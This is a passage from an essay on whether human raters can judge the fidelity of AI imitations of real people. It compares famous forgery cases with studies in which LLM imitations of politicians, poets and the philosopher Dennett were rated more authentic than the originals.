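The *Emmaus* seems to support his view. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, points to the figures' deep-set, hollow eyes, which are closer to photographs of 1930s celebrities than to Vermeer's portraits. She argues that people of the time valued such features without noticing them, and so thought more highly of the picture. In an interview excerpted in *Finding the present in the past*, the art historian Jonathan Lopez says that a good fake offers a version of the past "that seems hauntingly up to date".

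The dates fit less well. Richardson complained in 1950 that the faces in these pictures had Marlene Dietrich's heavy-lidded eyes, only thirteen years after Bredius praised the *Emmaus*. Taste doesn't usually change that fast, and the forger had confessed in the meantime. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books also points out that the *Emmaus* was on public view for only a couple of years before it went into storage because of the war, so few people had much time to study it.

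Other fakes went undetected for far longer. Experts authenticated two small pictures, *The Lacemaker* and *The Smiling Girl*, as Vermeers in the 1920s. The National Gallery of Art in Washington accepted both in 1937, reattributed them to a follower in 1973, and removed them from its permanent collection only in 1982. A second generation of viewers had also taken them for Vermeers. These fakes resemble Vermeer's known paintings much more closely than the *Emmaus* does, which may be why they fooled people for longer. Friedländer's observation is also biased, because a forgery that never comes to look dated may still be attributed to the master.

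The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a different account in *Languages of Art* (1968). He asked whether it matters which of two pictures is the forgery if you can't tell them apart by looking. He thought it did, because telling pictures apart takes practice and training as well as good eyesight (Allesøe, *Goodman and Cavell on fakes*). Someone who knows that one picture is a forgery has a reason to look for differences, and may eventually learn to see them.

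Goodman used van Meegeren to show how this works. An expert judging a new picture has to decide whether it is enough like the known Vermeers. Each time experts accepted a van Meegeren, it joined the known Vermeers and changed the standard for the next one. By the end of 1943, six of van Meegeren's biblical scenes had passed as Vermeers. An expert comparing the last of them with other biblical Vermeers would have had five van Meegerens and one real Vermeer, the Edinburgh picture. This helps explain why collectors and museums paid even more for the later fakes, which puzzled Richardson, who thought those fakes "blatant horrors". The war also contributed by hurrying buyers and keeping many genuine pictures out of sight.

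After van Meegeren confessed, scholars removed the fakes from the set of accepted works. They could also group the fakes as van Meegerens and ask which set a doubtful picture belonged to. The forgeries turned out to look just like the religious scenes van Meegeren had painted under his own name in the 1920s. Arie Bob de Vries listed 43 works by Vermeer in his 1939 book and 35 in the 1948 edition, and said the affair had "opened my eyes completely".

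Irvin argues that an undetected forgery also distorts people's understanding of genuine works. Van Meegeren forged de Hooch and Frans Hals as well as Vermeer, so before he was exposed, the three painters would have seemed to share features that were really van Meegeren's. False quotations can do similar damage. Someone who believes the "Be the change" slogan is Gandhi's judges the next quotation attributed to him against a slightly wrong idea of Gandhi.

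Anyone who knows that a picture is fake can find something wrong with it, so it is hard to tell how much viewers learned to see and how much is hindsight. A version of *The Procuress*, a brothel scene by Dirck van Baburen, provides a small test. The Courtauld Institute in London received it in 1960 as a van Meegeren forgery. *Courtauld "fake" exposed as a real Dutch period piece* (Bailey, 2009) reported new research that declared it a genuine seventeenth-century painting. Essential Vermeer records that a chemical analysis in 2011 confirmed it as a forgery after all. Researchers had known for over sixty years what van Meegeren's work looked like, but they still needed chemical evidence to settle the question.

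### Shakespeare's papers and Hitler's diaries

Forged texts are closer than forged paintings to what persona raters see. In December 1794 William Henry Ireland, a nineteen-year-old law clerk in London, gave his father a forged deed with Shakespeare's signature on it. His father, a collector who worshipped Shakespeare, was delighted. Over the next year William Henry forged love letters, a letter from Queen Elizabeth, a manuscript of *King Lear* and an entire unknown play, *Vortigern*. He said they came from a gentleman who wished to remain anonymous.

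Ireland wrote what admirers of Shakespeare wanted to read. A document published in 1790 had suggested that Shakespeare's father was a secret Catholic, so Ireland forged a profession of faith that presented Shakespeare as a good Protestant. The coarse jokes in the plays embarrassed critics of the time, so he cleaned up *King Lear*. The biographer James Boswell knelt and kissed the papers. The famous classical scholar Samuel Parr and the poet laureate both signed a certificate of belief in them. These men were highly educated, but few of them knew much about Elizabethan documents.

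Experts were harder to convince. The antiquary Joseph Ritson inspected the papers and privately concluded that they were forgeries. In March 1796, Edmond Malone, the leading editor of Shakespeare, published more than 400 pages of objections based on the published versions. The spelling, full of doubled consonants and final e's, matched no known writer of the period. In the letter from Elizabeth, addressed to Shakespeare at the Globe theatre, she told him that the Earl of Leicester would attend a performance, but Leicester died in 1588 and the Globe didn't open until 1599. Malone also compared the handwriting with authentic letters by the same people. His objections relied very little on how he thought Shakespeare should sound.

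*Vortigern* opened at the Drury Lane theatre two days after Malone's book came out. The audience laughed it off the stage, and there was no second performance. Their reaction is weak evidence that ordinary theatregoers could hear what the scholars had missed, because newspapers had been arguing about the papers for a year, many people came expecting a fraud, and the lead actor, John Philip Kemble, made sure that they noticed the worst lines. Ireland confessed later that year.

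This case supports the hypothesis about non-experts better than van Meegeren's does, because the forgeries mostly convinced people without specialist knowledge and failed to convince most specialists. However, no one counted how many visitors to the Irelands' house left unconvinced.

The Hitler diaries almost reverse the pattern. In April 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had about sixty volumes of Adolf Hitler's private diaries. The forger, Konrad Kujau, had filled them largely with dull entries about appointments, speeches and Hitler's health. They didn't sound much like the ranting Hitler of popular memory, and historians knew that he disliked writing by hand. Anyone who judged the diaries by the standard picture of Hitler had good grounds for suspicion, and several historians objected on those grounds.

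Hugh Trevor-Roper, the historian who had written the classic account of Hitler's last days, examined the forged Hitler diaries in a Swiss bank vault and declared them genuine in *The Times*. He found it hard to believe that anyone would forge so much material, and *Stern* had falsely assured him that tests had confirmed the paper's age. In his article he accepted that historians might have to revise their ideas about Hitler's writing habits. He changed his mind within days and said so at *Stern*'s press conference.

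Handwriting specialists had also approved the diaries. They had compared sample pages with other documents attributed to Hitler, but Goodman's account applies here because Kujau had forged some of those documents too. The historian Eberhard Jäckel, an early sceptic about the diaries, had printed some of Kujau's forgeries in a scholarly edition of Hitler's early writings.

The German Federal Archives established in early May that the diaries were forged. The paper contained a whitening agent that manufacturers introduced only after the war, and many entries followed a published collection of Hitler's speeches, including its mistakes. Kujau's Hitler was out of character, but the number of volumes, the story of their origin and the apparent match in handwriting persuaded people for a while to set their expectations aside. Distrusting whatever sounds typical is therefore not enough to protect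 a judge from error.

### Looking where nobody thinks to imitate

Art experts talk about the "eye", a connoisseur's intuitive sense of who made a picture. Burke (2025), in *Connoisseurship and Art History*, stresses that such intuition needs to be checked against evidence. In the 1870s the Italian critic Giovanni Morelli proposed a way to check it without relying on the features everyone expects.

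Morelli had trained in medicine and comparative anatomy. He reasoned that a master's famous features, such as the smiles of Leonardo's women or the upturned eyes of Perugino's saints, are poor evidence of authorship because pupils and copyists imitate them. He advised looking instead at earlobes, fingernails and the shape of hands, which painters do out of habit and copyists don't bother to study. Earlier connoisseurs had often started from the whole work instead. *The history of art history* (2012) describes how the eighteenth-century English painter Jonathan Richardson judged authorship by a work's overall effect.

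Morelli's best-known success was identifying a sleeping Venus in Dresden as an original by Giorgione. The gallery had catalogued it as a later copy of a lost Titian. Scholars still accept Morelli's attribution, though most now think Titian finished the picture.

The method might have helped in 1937. Irvin cites the limp hands in van Meegeren's forgeries as a sign that the forger knew little about anatomy. A writer in The Spectator (1951) reports that shortly before his death van Meegeren said the hands should have given him away, since they were unlike any of Vermeer's. Authorship verification relies on the same idea when it counts common small words.

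Critics of Morelli objected that a painter doesn't draw every ear the same way. Painters' habits change over a long career, and workshop assistants learn to draw as the master does. Rival connoisseurs suspected that Morelli really recognised pictures by their general look and examined the ears afterwards to convince other people. The method also relies on securely attributed works to show how the master drew ears, so a forgery among them would distort the results. It becomes somewhat less effective once it is public, because a forger could study the drawings of typical hands and ears that Morelli published.

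Biblical scholars faced a similar difficulty with the sayings of Jesus. His followers passed these on for decades before anyone wrote the Gospels, and could have attributed their own beliefs to him. If a saying fits what the early church taught, Jesus may have said it or the church may have made it up. Scholars who use the criterion of dissimilarity, which the German theologian Ernst Käsemann set out in a 1953 lecture, trust a saying that resembles neither the Judaism of the time nor the teaching of the early church, because followers had little reason to invent it. A standard example is Jesus' reply to a man who wanted to bury his father before joining him: "Let the dead bury their own dead." Burying a parent was a solemn duty for Jews and remained one for Christians.

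Some invented numbers show what the criterion gains and loses. Suppose that the tradition contains 100 sayings, 60 of them genuine.

| | Resembles Judaism or the church | Resembles neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Invented | 38 | 2 | 40 |

The criterion keeps the 17 sayings that resemble neither, and 15 of them (88%) are genuine, compared with 60% in the tradition as a whole. But it rejects 45 of the 60 genuine sayings because they are too typical.

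This is the standard objection, and it concerns distortion as well as the number of sayings lost. In the example, only a quarter of what Jesus really said was strange, but nearly everything in the reconstruction is. The British scholar Morna Hooker argued in the early 1970s that the criterion can find what was unique about Jesus but not what was characteristic of him. He was a Jew who taught other Jews, and his followers presumably learned something from him, so a Jesus who agrees with neither group is as distorted as one who agrees with the church on everything. The same method would distort Gandhi. His advice to choose violence over cowardice passes easily, since few admirers would have made it up, but a Gandhi built only from such passages would hardly seem an advocate of non-violence.

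Hooker also pointed out that scholars know too little about first-century Judaism and the early church to be sure that a saying was unusual. New evidence about either could show that a saying classed as dissimilar was ordinary. Followers of Jesus disagreed among themselves, so a saying that embarrassed one community might have suited another.

Defenders such as Norman Perrin, who gave the criterion its best-known form in 1967, replied that it provides a reliable minimum, to which scholars can add sayings that are consistent with it or appear in several independent sources. In the 1990s Gerd Theissen and Dagmar Winter proposed replacing it with a criterion of plausibility, under which scholars check whether a saying makes sense in its Jewish setting and helps explain what the church later believed. Their criterion recovers many typical sayings, but it also readmits inventions that a well-informed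 follower could have produced.

The two methods are still useful. An unexpected feature that turns out to be genuine is strong evidence of who produced something, and researchers can use unexpected but genuine answers to test raters. That doesn't mean a good portrait should consist of such features.

### How far the cases reach

Nobody knows how many forgeries have never been detected, and chance often decided which ones came to light. Van Meegeren confessed because he faced a charge of collaboration, and he joked to a reporter that if he died in jail, "My paintings will become original Vermeers once more." An essay in The New York Review of Books describes Reinhold Vasters, a nineteenth-century German goldsmith who made large numbers of fake Renaissance treasures and was found out long after his death through his surviving working drawings. Artnet News' *Why Do Forgeries Sometimes Deceive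 Experts* (2021) argues that without a confession, the lawsuits over fake modern paintings sold by New York's Knoedler gallery would have become contests of opinion, since the gallery had experts on its side too.

Known forgeries may overstate or understate how much forgers depend on stereotypes, because they include only the fakes that were caught. A forger who follows the record closely leaves less for later judges to catch, so the fakes still in museums may be more faithful than the known ones. But a fake that fits an expectation people still hold is also hard to detect, and there may be many of those.

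The sample is further skewed because historians write about forgeries that fooled great scholars or sold for enormous sums, and rarely about fakes that a junior curator quickly rejected. The famous cases therefore can't show how often experts make mistakes, or whether experts make more mistakes than other people. Bredius was also the first person to open the Dutch notarial archives, which supplied much of what is known about seventeenth-century painters. Werner Spies, whom the German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi deceived, was a respected authority on the painter Max Ernst.

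Most victims also had more to consider than the work itself. Van Meegeren, Kujau and Beltracchi all supplied stories about where their forgeries came from, such as a family estate or a crashed aeroplane, and the buyers had money or reputations at stake. Van Meegeren doubted that the experts would have known whose work his pictures were meant to be without the false signatures. Persona raters get no such story, but they do have the equivalent of a signature, because they learn from the instructions whose voice to expect.

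The cases provide little direct evidence about non-experts. A major museum had told the crowds who went to see the *Emmaus* in Rotterdam that it was a Vermeer, and no one showed them the picture without a label. The cases do show that a judge can prefer an imitation to the real person's work when the imitation meets an expectation, as Bredius did, and that expertise doesn't always prevent this. Experiments would be needed to tell whether experts fall for language models in the same way.

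Expertise even helped to cause the mistake about the *Emmaus*. Someone who knew Vermeer only as a painter of women in sunlit rooms would have had good reason to doubt a gaunt Christ at a supper table, while those who had studied him for years could believe it came from a lost Italian phase. But the simpler expectation would have failed with other pictures. In 1882 a collector bought *Girl with a Pearl Earring* at auction, as the work of an unknown master, for about two florins, largely because it didn't look like a Vermeer at the time.

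## When imitations are rated more authentic than the real person

The people who believed in famous forgeries often had money or reputations at stake and had heard a story about where the work came from. Researchers can remove those influences by asking ordinary people to judge real and imitated answers. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, using *Question Time*, a BBC television programme where an audience questions a panel of politicians, journalists and other public figures.

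The researchers started with 520 answers that 112 panellists had given in 2020 and 2021. For each answer, they told OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to respond to the same question in the role of that panellist, in about 200 words and a conversational tone. The prompt included the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article, which covers details such as career, party and offices held. It included none of the panellist's own words, though some may have been in the model's training data.

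In June 2024 the researchers recruited a representative sample of 948 British adults through an online panel. They told participants that the answers came from *Question Time*, but not that a model had written some of them. Some participants read single answers under the panellist's name, some read single answers along with the Wikipedia paragraph the model had used, and some compared the real answer and the imitation side by side.

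The table gives the size of the imitation's advantage as a rank-biserial correlation. To calculate it, a researcher ranks the differences between imitations and originals by size, then subtracts the share of the rank total that favours the originals from the share that favours the imitations. Zero means no overall preference, and 1 means every difference favoured the imitation.

| What participants saw | Authenticity | Relevance | Coherence |
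|---|---|---|---|
| One answer and a name | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Both answers side by side | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| One answer, a name and a biography | 0.25 | not asked | not asked |

The imitations were rated higher every time. Herbold told 404 Media that the authenticity ratings were "really surprising", since authenticity is supposed to be hard to fake. The University of Passau, where the team works, announced that participants had "overwhelmingly" preferred the imitations on all three qualities. That word is fair for relevance and coherence but too strong for authenticity, where an effect of 0.28 means that the ranks split about 64 to 36 in the imitations' favor. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), gives the authenticity effects for the same data as 0.66 for single answers and 0.22 for side-by-side comparisons,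 but on a different scale (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations).

Participants who saw one answer and a name had to agree or disagree that "The response to the question is authentic." This could mean that the panellist really said it, or that it sounds sincere. A minister who recites the party line on television gives a real answer that many viewers would call inauthentic. Participants who saw the biography judged a clearer statement, that the response "came from the speaker described above", and the imitations' advantage was less than half as large. Because these participants had both the biography and the clearer wording, the smaller advantage could be due to either or both. For persona evaluation, 0.25 is the more useful figure, because it comes from a question about who was speaking.

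### Stereotype, polish or a straight answer

GPT-4 Turbo's answers may have been rated more authentic because they matched what people expected of each panellist. But they were also smoother than ordinary speech and kept to the question, which could also explain the ratings.

The best evidence that expectations played some part is a control in which the researchers put real answers under the name and biography of another panellist, picked at random. These answers scored lower than they did under the right name, with an effect of 0.39 (a d of 0.46 in the earlier version). Polish can't explain the drop because the words were identical, so participants must have compared the answers with something they believed about the speaker.

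The raters' beliefs may have been very simple. Someone who reads that the speaker is a Conservative MP can reject a Labour politician's attack on the government without knowing anything else about either of them. The control also doesn't explain why imitations beat real answers when both had the right name. Finding out would have required putting imitations under the wrong names as well. If the misattributed imitations had beaten misattributed real answers by the same margin, the quality of the writing would be the more likely cause.

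The biographies provide a weak test of stereotype-matching. The model had worked from them, so participants who had just read them should have pictured the speaker similarly, which should have helped the imitations. Instead, the imitations' advantage was smaller than with a name alone. This is slight evidence against stereotype-matching, but the change in wording confounds the comparison, and a paragraph about someone's career may add little to what viewers already assume.

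Herbold and colleagues separately analysed participants who said they were familiar with the speaker. In this smaller group, the difference between real and imitated answers was no longer statistically significant, but the ratings had almost the same distribution as in the full sample, so the researchers attributed the change to the group's size. Familiarity did not visibly make people harder to fool, as it should have if ignorance were the cause. However, familiarity was self-reported, and people can recognise a panellist from television without knowing their views on policy.

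Participants who saw both answers also said whether the two were similar in content. They judged about half of the pairs dissimilar and about a third similar. Raters who judged authenticity by what they knew of a panellist's views should have favoured the imitation less when its content differed from the real answer. The correlation between similarity and the authenticity judgments was −0.16, which the researchers treat as no real relationship. Its sign is also the opposite of what such raters would produce. This is evidence against fidelity as the reason for the high scores, but it doesn't show whether raters preferred stereotypes or good prose, since either preference would produce the same result.

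Dissimilar content didn't usually mean a false position, however. The researchers read 50 of the 255 pairs that participants had called dissimilar:

- In 16 pairs, both answers took the same position but argued for it differently.
- In 14, only the model answered the question.
- In 13, the two answers took different positions.
- In five, both answered a question that didn't call for a position.
- In two, only the panellist answered the question.

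From this they estimate that about 13% of the imitations took a different position from the real panellist, though with a sample of 50 the true figure could easily be between 8% and 19%. GPT-4 Turbo therefore took the panellist's position most of the time, and participants who preferred its answer were seldom endorsing a view that the panellist had contradicted. The 13 pairs in which the two disagreed would best test whether raters notice a false position, but they are too few to settle the question.

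A strong rival explanation is that the imitations were more polished. The panellists were speaking live on national television with no chance to revise, and participants read transcripts, which leave out voice and gesture. The imitations had a more varied vocabulary and more abstract nouns, and they almost never used phrases like "I think", which the panellists used often. The researchers found that neither length nor spelling mistakes could account for the ratings, but they had no way to remove the difference in coherence. After learning which answers were AI-generated, 66 of the 248 participants who left comments wrote that the model's answers were better than the human ones.

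But polish doesn't explain all of the results either. When participants saw the answers side by side, the imitation's advantage in coherence was as large as before, at 0.87, but its advantage in authenticity fell by about half. If participants had simply taken coherence as a sign of authenticity, both advantages should have stayed about the same. Perhaps the direct comparison reminded some of them that real people tend to ramble.

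The imitations also stayed much closer to the question. They often repeated all its main words, which panellists rarely did, and in the sample of 50 pairs the panellist was usually the one who dodged. A direct answer may seem more honest, especially to a participant who takes "authentic" to mean sincere. Such a preference would be hard to explain by the stereotype of politicians, who made up half of the panellists. The public expects politicians to avoid questions, so raters who rewarded that image should have liked the evasions.

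None of these controls isolates the effect of stereotype. How far the result applies to moral exemplars depends partly on the source of the genuine answers. Gandhi, for example, edited newspapers, and much of what survives of his words is his own writing. A model's tidy prose would therefore give it less of an advantage over one of his articles than over a transcript of live speech.

### Poems that readers found easier

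Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested imitations of poets in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). Poets revise their work, so an imitation can't be rated higher just because it is tidier than live speech. Porter and Machery chose five lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five for each, regardless of quality.

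Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports that 1,634 people each read ten poems, half by one poet and half AI imitations of that poet, and sorted about 46% of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as rhythm and originality. Those who did not know who wrote the poems rated the AI poems higher on average. Those who believed a chatbot had written the poems rated them lower than those who believed a human had, regardless of the real author.

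Most participants were non-experts. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) notes in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that about two-thirds of them were "not familiar at all" with the poet in question and that 90% read poetry a few times a year at most. Those who reported more experience with poetry did not do measurably better.

Porter and Machery think people liked the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. When participants explained their guesses, they wrote that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than the AI ones. The human poem they most often mistook for AI was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", a satire on a newspaper's readers. They seem to have thought that difficult poems were incoherent and that a machine had written them. A preference for clear writing would produce this result even in readers with no preconception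 of Eliot.

Davis found that the imitations caught a poet's mood but almost nothing of the style. The Whitman imitations are expansive and celebratory, and the Plath imitations are pained and angry. But all five Whitman imitations rhyme, and Whitman is famous for verse that doesn't. Davis compares the imitations to the work of an untalented poet who had read only "a one-sentence summary" of each original, which is a fair description of writing from a stereotype. But a participant who had never heard of the poet wouldn't have had even that, and probably judged by an idea of what poems in general are like, which for many people includes regular rhyme.

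Davis devised a rule that does much better than the participants did. It labels a poem as AI if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas with one of two simple rhyme schemes. It sorts about 88% of the poems correctly, although it gets all five of Shakespeare's own sonnets wrong. Davis made up the rule after reading the collection, so it is an unfair standard for someone seeing ten poems for the first time. Some of the imitations also contained genuine verse, so participants who took these for human work were at least partly right. One "Chaucer" poem was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and one "Dickinson" poem began with a whole stanza by Dickinson herself.

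### The cues people use

Neither experiment measured which features of a text swayed each judgment. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) did measure this in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, though their texts imitated people in general rather than specific individuals. They collected self-descriptions by Airbnb hosts, freelance workers and users of a dating site, then trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 to write similar ones. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants judged which descriptions were AI-generated.

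In the three main experiments, participants were right 51.7% of the time. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no difference, nor did telling others after each answer whether they were right. But their guesses agreed with one another slightly more often than they would by chance, which suggests that they shared some mistaken ideas.

Jakesch and colleagues looked for these ideas by fitting two statistical models to the same features of the text. One predicted which descriptions participants would call AI-generated, and the other predicted which ones really were.

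| Feature of the text | Participants' guess | Actual source it pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical passages | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Conversational words | Human | Human |
| Grammatical problems | AI | Human |
| Long words and rare word pairs | AI | Human |
| Contractions such as "I'm" | Human | AI |
| Family topics, "I" and "my" | Human | Neither |

Each cue had only a small influence. When a text had grammatical problems, the odds that a participant would call it AI-generated were about 5% higher, although the odds that it was AI-generated were about 15% lower. The misleading cues still cancelled out the useful ones. A simple program that relied only on other people's reports of nonsense and repetition was right 58.8% of the time.

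The researchers then exploited the mistaken cues. They trained software to predict which descriptions people would take for human, generated many new ones, and sampled from the top fifth. New participants took 65.7% of these for human writing, compared with 51.7% of the descriptions that people had really written. The researchers had selected for what readers expected, without making the models any better at writing. This is good evidence that an imitator who learns what judges expect can outscore the real person, which is one step in the argument about stereotype. It doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo did this with the *Question Time* panellists, since nobody had selected its answers to please raters.

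Polish doesn't always make a text more convincing. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 251 participants tried to tell real social media discussions from simulated ones and picked the real one 61% of the time. Meta's Llama 3 70B fooled them more often than OpenAI's GPT-4o, possibly because its text was less polished. People expect fluent paragraphs from a cabinet minister but not from strangers arguing online. An apparent general preference for polish may therefore partly be an expectation about how a particular kind of speaker sounds, which makes polish and stereotype harder to separate than their definitions suggest.

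### When a stereotype gives the model away

Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025), in *The Impostor is Among Us*, found that a stereotyped text can seem less genuine, which suggests that people don't always reward what fits their expectations. They studied personas, the fictional users that software designers invent to keep their customers in mind. Ten people with experience in human-computer interaction wrote one each, and GPT-4o wrote another ten. The researchers asked 54 people from an online panel to rate all twenty, and told them that some were AI-generated.

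The participants could tell GPT-4o's personas from human-written ones moderately well, with effects of about 0.4. They rated GPT-4o's personas as clearer, more consistent and more positive, but also more stereotypical. They found the two kinds equally believable.

Some participants suspected that a persona was AI-generated because it seemed stereotypical. One wrote that an IT worker in his twenties who builds computers and plays games is common in real life, but also a stereotype that AI "could easily generate". The same participant thought a ten-year-old boy's love of birds was too unusual for a machine to have invented. Both judgments were correct. Another participant found a human-written persona believable but "too stereotypical to be human crafted", and wrongly attributed it to AI. A third thought an elderly gardener with a fear of technology could be based on a real person because the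 description was typical of that age group.

The instructions probably explain much of the contrast with *Question Time*. Participants who believe every answer is real can use a stereotype only to judge whether an answer suits the speaker. Once they know that a model wrote some of the texts, they can also suspect that a very typical text is an imitation, and they count a cue against a text if they think imitators overuse it.

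The materials differed too. These personas weren't based on real people, so nobody could have a stereotype of the individual. GPT-4o's set was also conspicuously uniform, with ten white-collar workers whose hobbies often resembled their jobs. With only twenty personas, that uniformity may have helped reveal which ones the model wrote as much as any single stereotype did.

### Whether familiarity with AI could reverse the preference

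The models in the *Question Time*, poetry, self-description and fictional-user experiments were available by the middle of 2024. Since then, models have improved a great deal, and readers have had much more practice with their prose. With that practice, readers could come to suspect that smooth writing is AI-generated. Some of Lazik and colleagues' participants already treated words like "honed" and "permeating" as marks of AI. Seven of the people who commented on the *Question Time* experiment wrote that the high coherence had made them suspicious.

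*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes an earlier experiment, IMPersona, in which researchers built imitations of people from their text messages and had the imitations chat with those people's acquaintances. The two best predictors of whether an acquaintance would detect the imitation were how often the acquaintance and the real person texted each other and how much the acquaintance had used AI. So knowing the person and knowing AI may each help people detect imitations. In the 2026 experiment by Wellyanto and colleagues, people chatted with an imitation of someone they knew. Six participants noticed repetitive phrasing, and one said the imitation had the right tone but didn't reply as a real person would.

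Other results suggest that experience alone will not help much. Most of the *Question Time* participants said they were familiar with AI, and the imitations still got higher ratings. Feedback after every answer didn't help the people who judged self-descriptions. Davis expects that readers who saw five AI poems and five human ones beforehand would be very good at telling them apart. He may be right about that collection, where nearly every AI poem uses one of the same few rhyme schemes. Readers can learn such an obvious pattern quickly, but it won't help them once a newer model stops using it.

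More recent evidence is mixed. Even after researchers had made a model's moral judgments sound more human, participants in *A moral Turing test* identified them at above-chance rates, partly by relying on first-person language. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), 15 people read a Twitter conversation and chose which of two further replies sounded more like the original speaker. Seven chose the real reply, five chose the model's, and three said both. When the model had worked from a paraphrase without the speaker's slang and other informal touches, 14 of the 15 chose the real reply. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that an imitation is much harder to spot when its surface style is right.

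Even a complete reversal wouldn't make raters better judges of fidelity. They would be relying on a stereotype of AI instead of a stereotype of the person, and that can be just as wrong. Some of Lazik and colleagues' participants attributed human-written personas to a machine because the writer kept repeating the character's name. In most persona evaluations, the raters also know that a model wrote every answer, so detecting AI doesn't help them choose between two versions of Gandhi. They might prefer the one that sounds less like a chatbot. They would then rate "be the change you wish to see in the world" lower, but they could also rate Gandhi's real advice about cowardice and violence lower, because it uses the kind of neat opposition that many readers now associate with AI.

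## What expertise changes and what it does not

Most of the people who judged the *Question Time* answers and the AI poems knew little about the speaker or the poet. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested how much it helps to use judges who know the person's work well. They chose the American philosopher Daniel Dennett as their subject, who was then alive and could supply genuine answers.

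### Finding the real Dennett

In March 2022 the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on 15 books and 269 articles by Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, God and free will, and he answered each in 40 to 122 words. The model then answered each question four times. They threw out answers that were too short, and two that were unusable for other reasons, but never selected answers for being good or Dennett-like. They trimmed the rest to about the length of Dennett's own and made the punctuation uniform.

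Participants saw all five answers to a question and had to pick the human one, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Group | Number | Knowledge of Dennett | Asked to find | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett experts | 25 | 68% had read over 1,000 pages of his work | Dennett's answer | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 64% had read over 100 pages | Dennett's answer | 48% |
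| Online panel | 98 | 83% had never heard of him | "the actual human philosopher" | 24% |

The experts did far better than chance but fell short of the researchers' prediction that they would get at least 80% right. The blog readers, more than half of whom had an advanced degree in philosophy, did about as well as the experts. Some knowledge of Dennett, or of philosophy in general, evidently helped a great deal, but knowing his work in depth made no further measurable difference.

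The panel's 24% is too close to the 20% chance rate to rule out guessing. Hardly any of these non-experts could have had a stereotype of Dennett, since most had never heard of him and their instructions mentioned only "a well-known philosopher". At most they had an idea of how philosophers sound. The result shows that people do little better than guess when they have neither a record nor an expectation to go by, but not what they would do with Gandhi, whom almost every rater can picture.

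The experts' knowledge shows most clearly in the answers they rejected. For nine of the model's 40 answers, no expert mistook the answer for Dennett's. One of the model's answers called consciousness "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". Dennett spent much of his career arguing against that sort of mystery, and the experts gave the answer an average of 1.20 out of 5 for how much it was like something he might say. The panel gave it 3.59 for how much it was like something a real philosopher might say. Both ratings are reasonable, since plenty of philosophers talk that way.

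Some of the experts' success came from how the answers referred to people. Two questions asked about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett called "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model nearly always used their surnames. Experts got these two questions right 80% and 76% of the time, but averaged 44% on the other eight. GPT-3 is several generations behind current models, so experts would probably find an imitation by a current model harder to spot.

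### When experts choose the familiar answer

On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's.

One question was whether human beings have free will and what kinds of freedom are worth having. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, meaning he believed that people can be free even if physical causes determine everything they do. He replied, half-jokingly, that anyone who can ask for reasons and weigh them already has a kind of freedom, and that we would have to institutionalise a person who lost it. Eight of the 25 experts picked this answer. Eleven picked an answer in which the model called the question huge and complex and began to distinguish types of freedom, starting with freedom from physical constraint. Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that this is a standard compatibilist talking point. That probably made the answer tempting, although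 nothing in it is particular to Dennett.

The other question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five experts chose his answer. Eleven chose a model-generated answer that cited work at MIT and claimed that such robots were possible and that some might already exist. Eight chose an answer about how chess computers differ from people.

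Readers of Dennett know him for the view that we can credit a machine with beliefs whenever doing so lets us predict its behaviour. The experts chose answers that fitted what they had read of Dennett and rejected his real reply because it didn't. Despite their extensive knowledge, they were matching answers to a stereotype as the public did, although theirs was far more detailed and much closer to the truth.

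The experts' mistake is defensible, however, because the model's answer arguably agreed with Dennett's published position better than his own reply did. Dennett told the researchers afterwards that he wished he had added a sentence, because he did think of chess computers as very limited agents with beliefs about the position of the pieces. The experts were asked to identify which answer Dennett wrote. If they had been asked to find the answer closest to his views, some of them might have been right.

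On the robot question, 38% of the 47 panel members who answered were correct, compared with 20% of the 25 experts. The experts' knowledge may have hurt their judgment, as it did when the art historian Abraham Bredius welcomed a forged Vermeer that fitted his theories. But with so few respondents, the gap could be due to chance.

The model also slightly exaggerated Dennett's phrasing. The researchers found 124 different five-word strings from his published work in the model's 3,240 words (about 3.8 per hundred words) and 18 in Dennett's own 745 (about 2.4 per hundred). Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the model may in some respects be a "supernormal" Dennett, who uses his favourite turns of phrase more often than he did. The longer matches were mostly stock expressions of academic philosophy, so the model was exaggerating his style rather than his ideas.

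### Trained readers and general readers

Expertise can mean knowledge of a person's work or skill at reading. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing with 516 college-educated people from an online panel. Both groups judged imitations of 50 celebrated authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Margaret Atwood and Han Kang.

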